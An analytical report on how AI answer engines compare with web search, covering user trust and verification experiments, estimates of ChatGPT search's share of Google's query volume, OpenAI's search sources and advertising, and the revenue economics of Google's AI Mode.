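The colours worked mainly by prompting people to ask a follow-up question. Among people whose first query contained the whole comparison, 15 of the 31 who saw colours asked a useful one, compared with 2 of 19 in the control group. The colours led to only a little unnecessary checking. On the previous pair, where the answer was right, the figures were 5 of 24 and 2 of 19.

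The test conditions favoured the warnings. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the difficult pair, so asking again was very likely to help. A real engine might repeat its mistake. It might also be confident in a wrong answer, and a false number in green could be worse than one with no colour. Even in this favourable test, more than 40 percent of the people who saw warnings chose the wrong vehicle.

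In Li and Aral's experiment, similar colours lowered trust, and people spent about five seconds less on each page. But those participants had no decision to make and no search box for checking the answers. Li and Aral had used orange for claims on which they found conflicting evidence online, so it was reasonable to trust those claims less. A company that judged its designs by how much people trusted the answers would drop the colours, even though they can help people make better decisions.

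### What people learn from a summary

People may also learn less from an answer than from links, even when both contain the same facts. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tested this in seven experiments with 10,462 participants, according to Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). People who learned about a topic from a language model's summary reported shallower knowledge than those who used web search. In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad suggests that the convenience of a summary reduces learning because the work of finding and combining sources helps people learn.

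People can misjudge how much they have learned, so the researchers also had participants write advice from what they had found, then showed it to 1,501 other people without revealing how the writers had done their research. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that these readers found the advice from people who had used a language model less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which people who researched a question with ChatGPT reported less mental effort than those who used a search engine, but seemed to engage with the subject less deeply.

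PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* reports that Melumad and Yun's participants received the same payment regardless of how good their advice was. People with a personal reason to learn might read a summary more carefully or ask more questions. Shallow knowledge also matters more when someone is learning how to do something than when they only want a fact, such as the year a museum opened. It may also make it harder to notice when the next answer is wrong, though these experiments did not test that.

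### What people tell surveys

The Reuters Institute at Oxford University surveys people in many countries about news each year. In its 2026 survey, a fifth of respondents said they trusted answers from AI chatbots, while 37 percent trusted the news in general, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*. In the UK, only 6 percent trusted chatbot answers.

Many of these respondents rarely or never use a chatbot, so they were judging something they knew mainly by reputation. Among active users, 44 percent trusted AI-generated news, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

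Only 4 percent regularly clicked through to the original sources. A year earlier, many people had told the Reuters Institute that they verified AI answers, especially about health or politics, and treated them as a first pass before turning to other sources. The institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) therefore describes their trust as conditional. Both findings could be true if people check with a separate search instead of opening the citations. But people also tend to overstate habits that make them look careful, and Pew's browsing records showed very few clicks on the sources cited in AI Overviews.

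### Does distrust keep people away?

Use of news chatbots and Google's AI Mode has so far grown despite people's limited trust in them. This weakens one argument that ranked links will survive, which is that people will not switch to something they distrust. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) cites a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which Americans' use of AI increased while their views of it became more negative.

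People often use things they only partly trust. In the Reuters Institute survey, fewer than half of respondents said they trusted the news, but many of the rest presumably still read it. A person can also doubt AI in general but think it good enough for finding an egg substitute. People also see AI Overviews whether or not they trust them, because Google puts them at the top of the page.

Distrust may still slow the change. Only 4 percent use chatbots for news in the UK, where trust is very low, compared with 14 percent in South Korea. Press Gazette reports that low trust may be part of the reason for the UK figure. However, the institute found that chatbots spread faster in countries where people already get more of their news through online platforms, so distrust may explain only some of the difference. No survey can show how fast use would have grown if people had trusted the answers more.

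Use may also increase trust. Li and Aral found that people who often used generative AI trusted its answers more than those who rarely or never did. The frequent users may have used it because they already trusted it. But in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, Google users rated Bing's AI chat more highly after using Bing for two weeks. If familiarity has this effect, low trust among people who have barely tried AI answers is a poor predictor of what they will do later.

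Satisfaction fell and dropout was high in the group sent to AI Mode, which suggests that people object to losing their links altogether. That is different from refusing to read an answer that still has links below it.

### The cost of checking

The more serious danger may be that people trust answers too much in practice, because checking them takes away the time they save. In the SUV experiment, someone who got an answer from the AI tool and then repeated the research with links would have needed about 5 minutes, longer than with links alone. If a person checks a fraction *f* of answers this way, the AI tool saves time only when

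1.6 + 3.4*f* < 3.4, or *f* < 0.53

so they would have to leave almost half the answers unchecked to gain anything. Checking a specific claim is often quicker than researching it from scratch, which would make the limit less strict. But most checks also find nothing. At the 9 percent error rate that Oumi measured for AI Overviews, a person would have to check about 11 answers to find one mistake, which would take 38 minutes at 3.4 minutes each.

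Few people would spend 38 minutes to catch a wrong date, and that is reasonable. But they should check an answer about combining medicines, where the harm from one mistake could far outweigh that time. Careful users could therefore decide whether to check based on what is at stake, as many people told the Reuters Institute they do. It is harder to decide based on how likely an answer is to be wrong, because good and bad answers look alike.

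A useful design would make checking easier or show people where to look. Adding more links does not necessarily do either. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) warns that an interface that requires constant checking burdens its users, while one that only signals that an answer has sources may falsely reassure them. The broken links in Li and Aral's experiment falsely reassured people in this way.

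Asking a model to explain its answer can make people worse at checking it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) studied how people judge whether an AI tool has extracted the right information from documents. It compared three aids: the full source text, selected passages from it, and an explanation written by a language model. The explanations allowed quick judgments, but people who read them were less likely to detect errors. There were early signs that this problem was worse for complex answers. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive without adding independent evidence, while a source passage gives the reader something to compare the answer with.

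People can also combine the two kinds of search. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes students using AI to clarify a problem or draft an answer, then using a search engine to confirm the facts and revise the answer. Google's results page makes this fairly easy, but people still have to decide that an answer is worth checking.

Warnings can help with that decision if they appear mainly on doubtful claims. Google has offered a version of this in its Gemini chatbot, which can colour statements according to whether a web search finds similar or conflicting content. This is probably a better guide than the model's own confidence because it compares the answer with outside sources, though it will fail when those sources repeat the same mistake. Li and Aral note that only the search companies can test such designs on real searches, and doubt that the companies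 will publish the results.

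## ChatGPT search: how much of Google's use it has taken

ChatGPT was already popular before it could search the web well. At first it answered only from its training data, so it couldn't give yesterday's football scores. *ChatGPT Comes For Google's Lunch Money With 20% Search Volume Claim* (Velasco, 2026) quotes Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's work on ChatGPT for consumers, recalling that it once had no up-to-date information. It was therefore useful mainly for writing and coding.

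OpenAI tested web search in a separate prototype, SearchGPT, before building it into ChatGPT. Subscribers got it on October 31, 2024, and free users with an account on December 16, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024). Fry said that month that OpenAI was extending search to "hundreds of millions of users" (Fortune's *OpenAI opens ChatGPT internet search to all users* (2024)). Since February 5, 2025, people have not needed an account to use it.

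Habit kept people from trying the relaunched Bing, but not from trying ChatGPT. Switching to Bing meant leaving Google for another service that did the same job. ChatGPT's users had come for help with an essay or a program, and search was later added to a product they already used. ChatGPT also grew without default placement. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified in the government's case against Google that the vast majority of ChatGPT's users came through OpenAI's own website and apps. OpenAI had failed to agree terms with any maker of Android phones and could not afford Samsung's, according to Vasant (2025), in *OpenAI would buy divested Chrome browser, executive says in US DOJ-Google trial*.

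### When ChatGPT searches

Users can tell ChatGPT to search, but the choice is usually automatic. ChatGPT may search when a question would benefit from current information, and otherwise it answers from what it learned in training. If it skips a search it needed, the answer may be out of date.

Like Perplexity, ChatGPT rewrites the question before it searches. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein. ChatGPT might send a search provider the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", read the results, and follow up with "CHS-114 conference 2025", which names a particular drug. It can also add details the user left out. If someone who has told ChatGPT that they are vegan and live in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, it may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco".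 The help page also warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect.

### Whose index?

OpenAI has its own crawler, OAI-SearchBot, but it has also depended on other companies' search engines. Its launch announcement mentioned only "third-party search providers" and material from publishers it had agreements with. SiliconANGLE (2024) noticed that a help page named Bing as one provider, and OpenAI also names Bing in its instructions for business and university customers.

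Turley testified that OpenAI had run into "significant quality issues" with a search provider he did not name, which it noticed when comparing that provider's results with Google's. In July 2024 OpenAI asked to use Google's search API, which would let its software query Google's. It pointed out that Google already supplied search results to Meta's chatbot. Google refused in August, saying the arrangement would involve "too many complexities". Turley told the court he had known that Google might have little reason to offer a competitor good terms.

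OpenAI was meanwhile building its own index and hoped to answer 80 percent of queries from it. In testimony that the US Department of Justice later used as an exhibit, Turley said OpenAI was still far from that goal and expected the last 20 percent to be the hardest. A little over half of what people want from ChatGPT depends on long-tail queries, which few people make. A search engine with few users receives few of these queries, so it has less data to learn from. Michael Schechter, a Bing executive, described the same difficulty at Microsoft. If Bing gets few local queries, its Copilot chatbot might not be able to search effectively for a good pizza restaurant nearby.

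In August 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI was using Google's search results. Two people with knowledge of the matter said OpenAI got them by scraping, or copying them from Google's pages with automated software. One of them said the data helped ChatGPT answer questions about news, sport and share prices. A longer extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Challenging Google* names the supplier as SerpApi, which Reddit is suing along with Perplexity. SerpApi still listed OpenAI as a customer on its website in May 2024. Search Engine Land noted that OpenAI's public account of its sources mentioned its crawler, Bing and licensed publishers, but not Google.

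An experiment by the marketing site Backlinko supports the report. According to the consultancy Digitalis, Backlinko invented a word, published a page about it and blocked every crawler except Google's. After Google indexed the page, Backlinko asked ChatGPT about the word and got a specific summary that used much of the page's phrasing. If the other crawlers respected the block, this is good evidence that Google's results can reach ChatGPT, though a test of one word can't show how often that happens.

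Ahrefs' *ChatGPT May Scrape Google, but the Results Don’t Match* (2025) found that the pages ChatGPT cites match Google's results less closely than one would expect. ChatGPT could still be scraping Google, because it rewrites questions before it searches and so may receive Google's results for different words. It can also mix those results with pages from Bing or its own index. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索查询量已达谷歌20%* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Verge, The Verge thought in November 2026 that ChatGPT probably still relied heavily on Bing, and noted continuing speculation that some queries go to Google.

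### One-fifth, 12 percent or 7.5 percent

On November 2, 2026, at an OpenAI dinner in New York, Fry said that ChatGPT's "search-like queries" had reached roughly one-fifth of Google's volume. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google’s* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that Fry did not give Google's query volume or specify the period or region compared. Two marketing software companies, Ahrefs and seoClarity, had published lower estimates of 12 and 7.5 percent.

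Ahrefs started with the total number of prompts. ChatGPT handled about 2.5 billion a day in July 2025. Google had announced in January 2025 that it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 13.7 billion a day. The ratio is

2.5 ÷ 13.7 ≈ 18 percent

This is close to Fry's one-fifth, but it counts every prompt as a search, including requests to fix a program, write a wedding speech or shorten it.

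To remove such prompts, both companies used *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 study in which researchers at OpenAI and Harvard analysed 1.5 million conversations. They classified 24 percent of use as seeking information and 51.6 percent as "asking", a broader category that includes requests for advice. In *ChatGPT Has 12% of Google's Search Volume*, written for Ahrefs, Stox considers both shares too low for a comparison with Google, because people also use Google to translate, calculate and solve coding problems. From the study's examples, Stox judged that 65 percent of ChatGPT prompts were for things people traditionally searched for on Google. That makes 1.625 billion prompts a day, or 12 percent of Google's volume.

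seoClarity kept the 51.6 percent but assumed that people need between 1.2 and 1.4 prompts to complete one search task. With a slightly higher count of 2.627 billion messages a day, from June 2025, and the middle of that range, the estimate is

2.627 × 0.516 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.04 billion tasks a day

This is about 7.5 percent of 14 billion, the lower of seoClarity's two figures for Google's daily searches. But the calculation divides only ChatGPT's figure by 1.3, while Google's total still counts each refined search separately. This makes ChatGPT's share look smaller than it is.

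| Estimate | Date of ChatGPT data | What counts as a search | Share of Google's volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | July 2025 | Everything people type | 18% |
| Stox, preferred | July 2025 | Things people traditionally searched for on Google | 12% |
| Stox, "asking" | July 2025 | Requests for information or advice | 9.4% |
| seoClarity | June 2025 | "Asking", with follow-up prompts combined | 7.5% |
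| Stox, narrowest | July 2025 | Requests for information only | 4.4% |
| Fry | November 2026 | "Search-like queries" | About 20% |

The outside estimates would undercut Fry's claim, as Ehsan thinks they do, if they described the same period. But Ahrefs published its estimate in February 2026 using data from July 2025. One-fifth of Google's 13.7 billion daily searches is about 2.7 billion, which is more than all of ChatGPT's daily prompts in July 2025. If 65 percent of prompts are still searches, ChatGPT would now need 4.2 billion prompts a day to reach 2.7 billion searches, or 1.7 times as many as in July 2025. This is plausible, since OpenAI says ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. If only 24 percent are searches, it would need 11.4 billion, which is much less plausible. Both requirements are somewhat too low because Google's volume has grown since January 2025.

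The larger problem is that Fry's definition of a search is unclear. Ehsan quotes it as anything people "would have traditionally gone to a traditional search engine for". Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quotes Fry as saying a search happens whenever someone asks a question and ChatGPT goes to the web. The Verge's account, as 凤凰网 summarizes it, also requires a web search and excludes tasks such as defining a term. Asking what "amortization" means counts as a search under the first definition, since people often look up words on Google, but not under The Verge's.

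If the count depends on ChatGPT searching the web, it can also rise without any change in what people ask. In spring 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had made more than a billion web searches in one week, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT search hits a billion weekly queries*. That is about 143 million a day, or 1 percent of Google's volume. Growing to one-fifth of Google's volume in a year and a half would mean about 19 times as many searches. More users and more questions probably account for some of that growth, but OpenAI could also have set ChatGPT to search more often.

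Estimates based on clicks are much lower. Stox found that Google supplied nearly 40 percent of the traffic to 76,000 websites and ChatGPT 0.21 percent, a ratio of 190 to 1. But ChatGPT's users click less, so this understates how much they search. Peec AI, another marketing software company, corrected for the difference by assuming that about 40 percent of Google searches lead to a click on another site, compared with about 5 percent of AI answers. At those rates, an earlier click-based share of 0.6 percent becomes

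0.6 × 40 ÷ 5 = 4.8 percent

Peec AI's overall estimate for October 2025 was between 4 and 12 percent. The 5 percent click rate comes partly from measurements of Google's AI Mode, and people may click more or less often in ChatGPT.

Most of this evidence fits a ChatGPT share of about 10 percent in mid-2025 and between 10 and 20 percent now. Either share would make ChatGPT larger than Bing, which Stox estimates handles 1.2 billion searches a day. Clicks matter more to publishers, and Stox calculates that a search-like prompt in ChatGPT sends 96 percent fewer visits to websites than a Google search does.

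### Searches moved and searches added

Even an exact share would not show how many searches Google has lost, because people also ask ChatGPT things they would never have typed into Google. *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* (Southern, 2026) reports Similarweb's finding that 95 percent of ChatGPT users still use Google. This shows very few of them have abandoned Google, but someone who now uses it once a month instead of ten times a day is presumably still in the 95 percent.

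Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Access Tied To 9% Drop In Traditional Search*, describes other research that links wider access to ChatGPT search with a 9 percent fall in traditional searches. The two findings are compatible. Suppose someone who used to make 100 Google searches a month now makes 91 and also asks ChatGPT 30 questions. They still use Google, and at most 9 of the 30 questions replaced a Google search. The rest are new, or would have gone to a friend or a book. Counting every ChatGPT question as a lost Google search would therefore greatly overstate Google's loss.

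A 9 percent loss is also compatible with Google's record number of queries, since the total would still have risen if searches would otherwise have grown by more than about 10 percent. Google's own AI answers may have contributed to that growth. Amit Mehta, the judge in the government's case, noted that AI Overviews had increased Google searches in the United States by 1.5 to 2 percent, according to MLex. He concluded in 2025 that chatbots might be having some effect on the use of search engines but had not removed the need for them. No measurement since then contradicts his conclusion, and a 9 percent loss is well short of the 25 percent that Gartner forecast.

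ChatGPT is no longer the only AI service taking searches from Google. Similarweb's July 2026 report describes a market that is growing quickly and splitting among several products (Constantin, 2026, *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*). The combined effect of these products has also become harder to measure. A usage report in November 2026 counted 76 billion AI sessions a month, but its publishers dropped their usual comparison with search engines because they could no longer make it reliably (Southern, 2026, *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*). A single session may include a search, a translation and help with a letter, and Google's AI Mode turns part of an ordinary search engine into a chatbot. Visits from AI services to other websites had grown but were still a small share of traffic.

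### Advertisements below a billion users' answers

OpenAI launched ChatGPT search in 2024 without advertising and said it had no plans to add any. Axios noted in *OpenAI's new search engine sets off sparks of change* that many consumer products start this way and add advertisements once serious revenue is possible. OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States in February 2026, and by the end of August they were running in more than 40 countries, according to *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元* (杨, 2026).

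Most ChatGPT users see the advertisements because they use the free version or Go, a cheaper subscription. At first each advertisement showed a company's name, its logo and a link. In October OpenAI announced that it would add pictures of sponsored products and services.

OpenAI promises to label advertisements and keep them separate from answers. It says that advertisements do not influence the answers and that advertisers cannot see users' private chats. Users can't easily check the claim about influence. On a page of links, they can compare the advertisements with the organic results and with another search engine's ranking. When an answer recommends one brand of running shoe, they can't tell whether the advertiser's money affected it, and the answer might change the next time anyway. OpenAI has a reason to keep its promise, since people might stop asking about purchases if they suspected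 that advertisers could buy recommendations, but it also has more to gain from breaking it as advertising grows.

Fry told reporters that advertising had not harmed the product or its use, and that most people did not seem to mind it. This is the company's own account, but ChatGPT kept adding users after the ads appeared.

OpenAI announced on August 31, 2026, that its annualized advertising revenue had reached $1 billion less than 200 days after the launch. Tens of thousands of advertisers were using the service by then, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Perplexity's sponsored questions had earned too little to continue, so the size of the audience may matter more than the idea. But many of the advertisers may still be experimenting. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported that several days before the announcement, advertising agencies were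 complaining on LinkedIn that they were not seeing results from ChatGPT advertisements.

A rate of $1 billion a year is $250 million a quarter. Google's search business took in $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 250 times as much. If ChatGPT really handles one-fifth as many searches, its advertising revenue per query is about one-fiftieth of Google's:

(0.25 ÷ 63.35) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 0.02

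With seoClarity's share of 7.5 percent, it would be about one-nineteenth. Both results are rough, because ChatGPT's advertising revenue may have grown since August and some of it probably comes from conversations that are not searches. Subscriptions also pay for many of its answers. Still, ChatGPT has taken a much larger share of people's questions than of the money advertisers spend on search.

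## Google AI Mode: conversational search and its lower advertising revenue

AI Mode, Google's conversational search feature, has more than a billion monthly users, but in October 2026 Google told investors that AI Mode queries earn less than ordinary searches. The gap matters more as use of AI Mode grows, because Google still gets about half its revenue from search. OpenAI has a similar but larger problem.

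### How a conversation works

Suppose someone needs a washing machine that fits a 24-inch space, is quiet enough to run at night and costs under $800. In ordinary search they might type "24-inch washing machine", then "quietest washing machine", and read a few results and reviews from each. In AI Mode they can put all three conditions into one question. The system uses query fan-out, which splits the question into several background searches, perhaps for dimensions, noise ratings and current prices. A Gemini model then reads the results and writes a recommendation with links.

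AI Overviews can use fan-out too, but in AI Mode the answer fills the page and the conversation continues below it. The system keeps the earlier exchange as context, so a user comparing washing machines can ask "which of those also dries?" Mistakes can persist in that context too, so if the model misread one machine's width at the start, it may keep recommending that machine in every later answer.

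People seem to ask AI Mode more complicated questions. Pichai said its queries are about three times as long as ordinary ones, and that roughly one in five includes voice, images or documents (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*). Users in nearly 200 countries and territories can also connect Gmail and Google Photos so that answers take their own messages and pictures into account (Google, *A new era for AI Search*). This is off by default.

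### What is now the default

Google opened AI Mode to everyone in the United States in May 2025 and began testing an AI Mode button in the homepage search box in June. It began expanding AI Mode to other countries that summer, and Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, dates the global expansion to October. According to Rijo (2026), in *Is AI Mode doomed?*, Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind posted in September 2025 that AI Mode would become the default way to search, then said two days later that this did not mean it was replacing the main search engine. In December Google began testing a way for phone users to go straight from an AI Overview into AI Mode.

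That test became the basis of the redesign of May 19, 2026. Google replaced its search box with one that expands as people type, suggests ways to phrase a question, and accepts images, files, videos and open Chrome tabs. It also joined AI Overviews to AI Mode worldwide, on computers and phones. Google called this the biggest upgrade to the search box in over 25 years, but it did not make AI Mode the default:

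| What the user does | What Google shows |
|---|---|
| Types a query and presses Enter | The ordinary results page, with links and sometimes an AI Overview |
| Asks a follow-up question from an AI Overview | AI Mode, with the first question and answer as context |
| Taps "Show more" on the results page | A transition from the overview into AI Mode |
| Taps the AI Mode shortcut under the search box | AI Mode from the first question |
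| Selects the Web filter | Links without generated answers |

People get an AI Overview without asking for one but have to do something to enter AI Mode. They may not always mean to enter it. According to 9to5Google, tapping "Show more" on an AI Overview leads into AI Mode, and someone who taps it may only want to read the rest of the summary. Google offers no setting that turns off AI Overviews or AI Mode, so the Web filter is the main way to get plain links.

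### A billion users and 6.8 percent of searches

AI Mode accounted for 6.8 percent of searches in Similarweb's data for October 2026, according to Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*. AI Mode can have a billion users and still a small share of searches, because many people may use it for only a few of their searches. Someone who makes 100 Google searches a month and uses AI Mode for seven of them counts as a monthly user, though AI Mode handles only 7 percent of their searches.

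Google's own totals suggest that the figures are compatible. It handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 417 billion a month. If 6.8 percent of those went to AI Mode, the average for a billion users would be

0.068 × 417 ≈ 28 queries a month

or nearly one a day. A typical user probably makes fewer, because heavy users raise the average and one conversation can contain many questions. Goodwin reports that the number of prompts per session more than doubled between January and October. The estimate also applies Similarweb's share to the whole world, and AI Mode may be more popular in some countries than others.

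Neither figure measures how many people prefer AI Mode to a page of links. Goodwin attributes the recent jump in AI Mode's use to AI Overviews, which fits with Google putting an entrance to AI Mode there. Google announced on the day of the May redesign that AI Mode had passed a billion users, many of whom had found it through the earlier buttons and tests. Battelle (2026), in *Google Has Lapped ChatGPT. Now What?*, instead credits the redesign with bringing in a billion people "almost overnight".

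If AI Mode queries kept doubling every quarter and other Google searches held steady, AI Mode would pass a third of all queries within three quarters. Such growth can't last long, but Google has reason to care how much these queries earn even while they are few.

### The third-quarter results

On October 28, 2026, Alphabet reported that revenue from search and related advertising had risen 12 percent from a year earlier, to $63.35 billion. It had risen 19 percent in the first quarter (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*) and 17 percent in the second. Revenue growth slowed while the number of queries was growing at its fastest rate in five years.

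Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, gave lower earnings from AI Mode as one reason. He also cited currency movements and changes in advertisers' spending, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026). Google did not say how much less an AI Mode query earns. Forrester's *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* (2026) considers all but one of Google's explanations temporary and says AI Mode's use is growing faster than its revenue.

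Alphabet's quarterly filing gives some idea of where the growth went. The number of clicks on advertisements rose 8 percent and the average price of a click rose 4 percent, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. Together these account for the whole increase in revenue:

1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.12

Over the first nine months of the year, clicks rose 11 percent, which implies growth of about 12 or 13 percent in the first half. The price of a click rose 4 percent in both periods, so most of the slowdown came from the number of clicks. Exchange rates change how many dollars Google receives for a click in Europe or Japan, but not how many people click, so currency probably explains less of the slowdown than the other two causes. Currency changes could still have hidden a larger rise in prices. The effect of AI Mode can't be separated from that of advertisers' spending using the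 filing, because people click on fewer advertisements both when an answer replaces them and when companies buy fewer. The click figures also include Gmail, Google Maps and Google's app store.

Alphabet's net income fell by about a quarter, to $26 billion, mainly because the company lost $8.66 billion on its shares in other companies after gaining $10.73 billion on them a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That swing of more than $19 billion is unrelated to search. Operating income, which excludes such gains and losses, rose 30 percent. By Huamani's figures, the investment loss also accounts for 55 of the 89 cents by which earnings per share missed analysts' forecasts.

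Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026) quotes The Register as suggesting that spending on infrastructure had reduced the profit. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on servers, data centres and other equipment, more than double what it spent a year earlier. But accounting rules spread that cost over the years the equipment is in use, so for now it mostly affects cash. Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more cash than its operations brought in. Not all of the equipment spending can be counted as a cost of AI Mode, because Google also rents computing power to other companies, and its revenue from that business doubled.

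Alphabet's shares fell 12.6 percent the next day, their largest one-day fall since the company began trading in 2004, and the company lost about $482 billion in market value. It is impossible to calculate how much of the fall was due to slower search growth, the missed forecasts or the prospect of even higher spending in 2027. The search slowdown was modest. If search revenue had again grown by 17 percent, Google would have received about $2.8 billion more in the quarter, or $11 billion over a year. The loss in market value was more than 40 times that annual amount, so investors were probably worried more about what would happen to Google's main business if people kept moving to AI Mode than about the missing revenue.

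### How AI Mode changes the average

The effect on revenue per query depends on how many queries go to AI Mode and how much each one earns. Suppose that an ordinary query earns *r*, that a share *s* of all queries goes to AI Mode, and that each of those earns a fraction *m* of *r*. The average is then

(1 − *s*)*r* + *smr* = *r*[1 − *s*(1 − *m*)]

which means that average revenue per query falls by *s*(1 − *m*). With *s* at Similarweb's 6.8 percent and an assumed *m* of one half, the fall is

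0.068 × (1 − 0.5) = 3.4 percent

At this share, average revenue per query could fall by at most 6.8 percent, even if AI Mode earned nothing. If AI Mode grew to 40 percent of queries and still earned half as much per query, the average would fall by 20 percent. If *m* rose to 0.8, the drop would be 8 percent.

AI Mode probably did not cause the whole slowdown. Suppose its share doubled from 3.4 percent in the second quarter to 6.8 percent in the third. With *m* at one half, the reduction in the average would have grown from 1.7 to 3.4 percent, and revenue growth would have slowed from 17 to about 15 percent, not 12. If AI Mode earned nothing, growth would still have been about 13 percent. This comparison assumes that every AI Mode query replaced an ordinary one, which maximizes the estimated loss of revenue. However, AI Mode may have a larger share in the United States, where a search is worth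 more to advertisers than in most countries, and its effect on revenue would then be larger.

Schindler told investors that most AI Mode queries are "incremental", meaning that people would not otherwise have made those searches on Google. Such queries reduce the average but add to the total. The table shows what happens to 100 queries, 6.8 of them in AI Mode, when an ordinary query earns $1 and an AI Mode query earns 50 cents:

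| | No AI Mode queries are additional | Half are additional | All are additional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries there would have been without AI Mode | 100 | 96.6 | 93.2 |
| Revenue without AI Mode | $100 | $96.60 | $93.20 |
| Revenue with AI Mode | $96.60 | $96.60 | $96.60 |
| Change in total revenue | −3.4% | 0 | +3.6% |

Google earns an average of 96.6 cents per query in every column, but it loses money in the first and gains in the last. More generally, if a fraction *a* of AI Mode queries is additional, AI Mode increases total revenue when

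*a* + *m* > 1

If most AI Mode queries are additional, then *a* is above one half, and AI Mode would have to earn less than half as much as ordinary search before it reduced Google's total revenue. This makes Google's two statements to investors harder to reconcile than they first appear. Either AI Mode queries earn much less than ordinary ones, or AI Mode has been adding revenue, but less than investors expected from the growth in queries. Google could show which is true by publishing *a* and *m*, but it has published neither.

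Google Search Console, a tool for website owners, counts each follow-up question in AI Mode as a new query. For GSC Wizard's *AI Mode Queries in Search Console*, Jan-Willem Bobbink classified the queries of 155 sites from June 2025 to September 2026 and looked for ones that make sense only as part of a chat. Replies such as "yes please" had grown 21-fold, and follow-up questions such as "what about salary" had grown 39-fold. Both grew from a small base, and GSC Wizard sells a tool for analysing such data.

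If Google counts each AI Mode message as a query in its reports to investors, some of the fall in revenue per query results from how queries are counted. Someone shopping for a washing machine might once have made two searches and clicked on one advertisement worth $2, which is $1 per query. In AI Mode, they might type five messages and click on the same advertisement. Revenue per query would fall to 40 cents, although Google would still earn $2.

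The formula also assigns the same value to all ordinary queries. Google loses little revenue if people use AI Mode mainly for questions about history or homework, but much more if they use it for shopping.

### Will the gap close?

Google expects AI Mode to earn more as more of its users see advertisements. According to Rijo, Google first tested advertisements in AI Mode in the United States, then extended them to ten more countries in the week of the results. AI Mode queries in those ten countries therefore probably earned little or nothing from advertising during the third quarter, which would lower *m* even if American users clicked on advertisements as often as before. This part of the gap should shrink as advertising expands in those countries.

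Google is also introducing multi-turn ads in the United States, which can appear as a conversation goes on. The person shopping for a washing machine might see nothing useful after the first question, then see a shop's ad once they have settled on a model. Schindler described many AI Mode queries as "upper funnel", a marketing term for questions people ask before they have decided what to buy. Advertisers can learn more from these questions than from a short search. A search for "washing machine" could come from someone whose machine is broken, while a request that mentions width, noise and budget gives advertisers a much better idea of what to offer. Microsoft made the same argument for the new Bing in 2023.

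AI Mode may also lead to advertising revenue that Google records as coming from ordinary search. For example, a person may choose a machine in AI Mode, then type its name into ordinary search and click on a retailer's advertisement there.

The shift from desktop computers to phones is an encouraging but imperfect precedent for Google. Advertisers at first paid less for clicks on phones, yet phones became a large source of search revenue, and the share of phone searches that led to an advertising click nearly tripled between 2016 and 2019. But phone searches still produced a list of links with room for advertisements. In AI Mode, one question can replace several searches, each of which would have had its own advertising auction. Users don't see the background searches that the system runs instead, so those searches can't be used to show them advertisements.

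The main reason to expect a lasting loss of advertising revenue is that a person who has read a recommendation may not need to compare shops, and Google can add only so many advertisements to a conversation before it becomes tiresome or people start to doubt the advice. Prices could rise as advertisers compete for fewer places. On other companies' websites, Google showed 14 percent fewer advertisements in the third quarter and charged 14 percent more for each, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. Search has shown no such effect so far, as the price of a click grew no faster than earlier in the year.

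Landymore (2026), in *Google’s Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, repeats a case from The New York Times. Marshall Evans, who buys advertising for small businesses, cut one client's monthly spending on Google search from $2,000 to $500 and moved the money to Reddit and streaming services. One client's budget is weak evidence about a business of this size, and Landymore's claim that fewer people are clicking on advertisements conflicts with the 8 percent rise in Alphabet's filing. Landymore also notes that search supplied less than half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time. Search revenue continued to rise, but its share fell because the cloud business grew faster.

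Landymore also blames AI Overviews for pushing advertisements out of sight. In an experiment, Agarwal and Sen found no measurable change in advertising clicks when they hid the overviews. AI Mode is therefore the more likely source of any loss, because it removes the ordinary results page, which overviews leave in place along with its advertising auctions.

Google also has to cover the cost of generating answers. Battelle had expected this cost to make a free AI search engine impossible, but in September 2026 he wrote that Google had solved the problem with its Flash models, which are built to be fast and cheap. Pichai reported in July that the cost of an AI Mode response had fallen to its lowest since launch, but did not give the amount. Google can accept a lower *m* when answers cost less, because its profit depends on how much of each query's revenue is left after paying for the answer.

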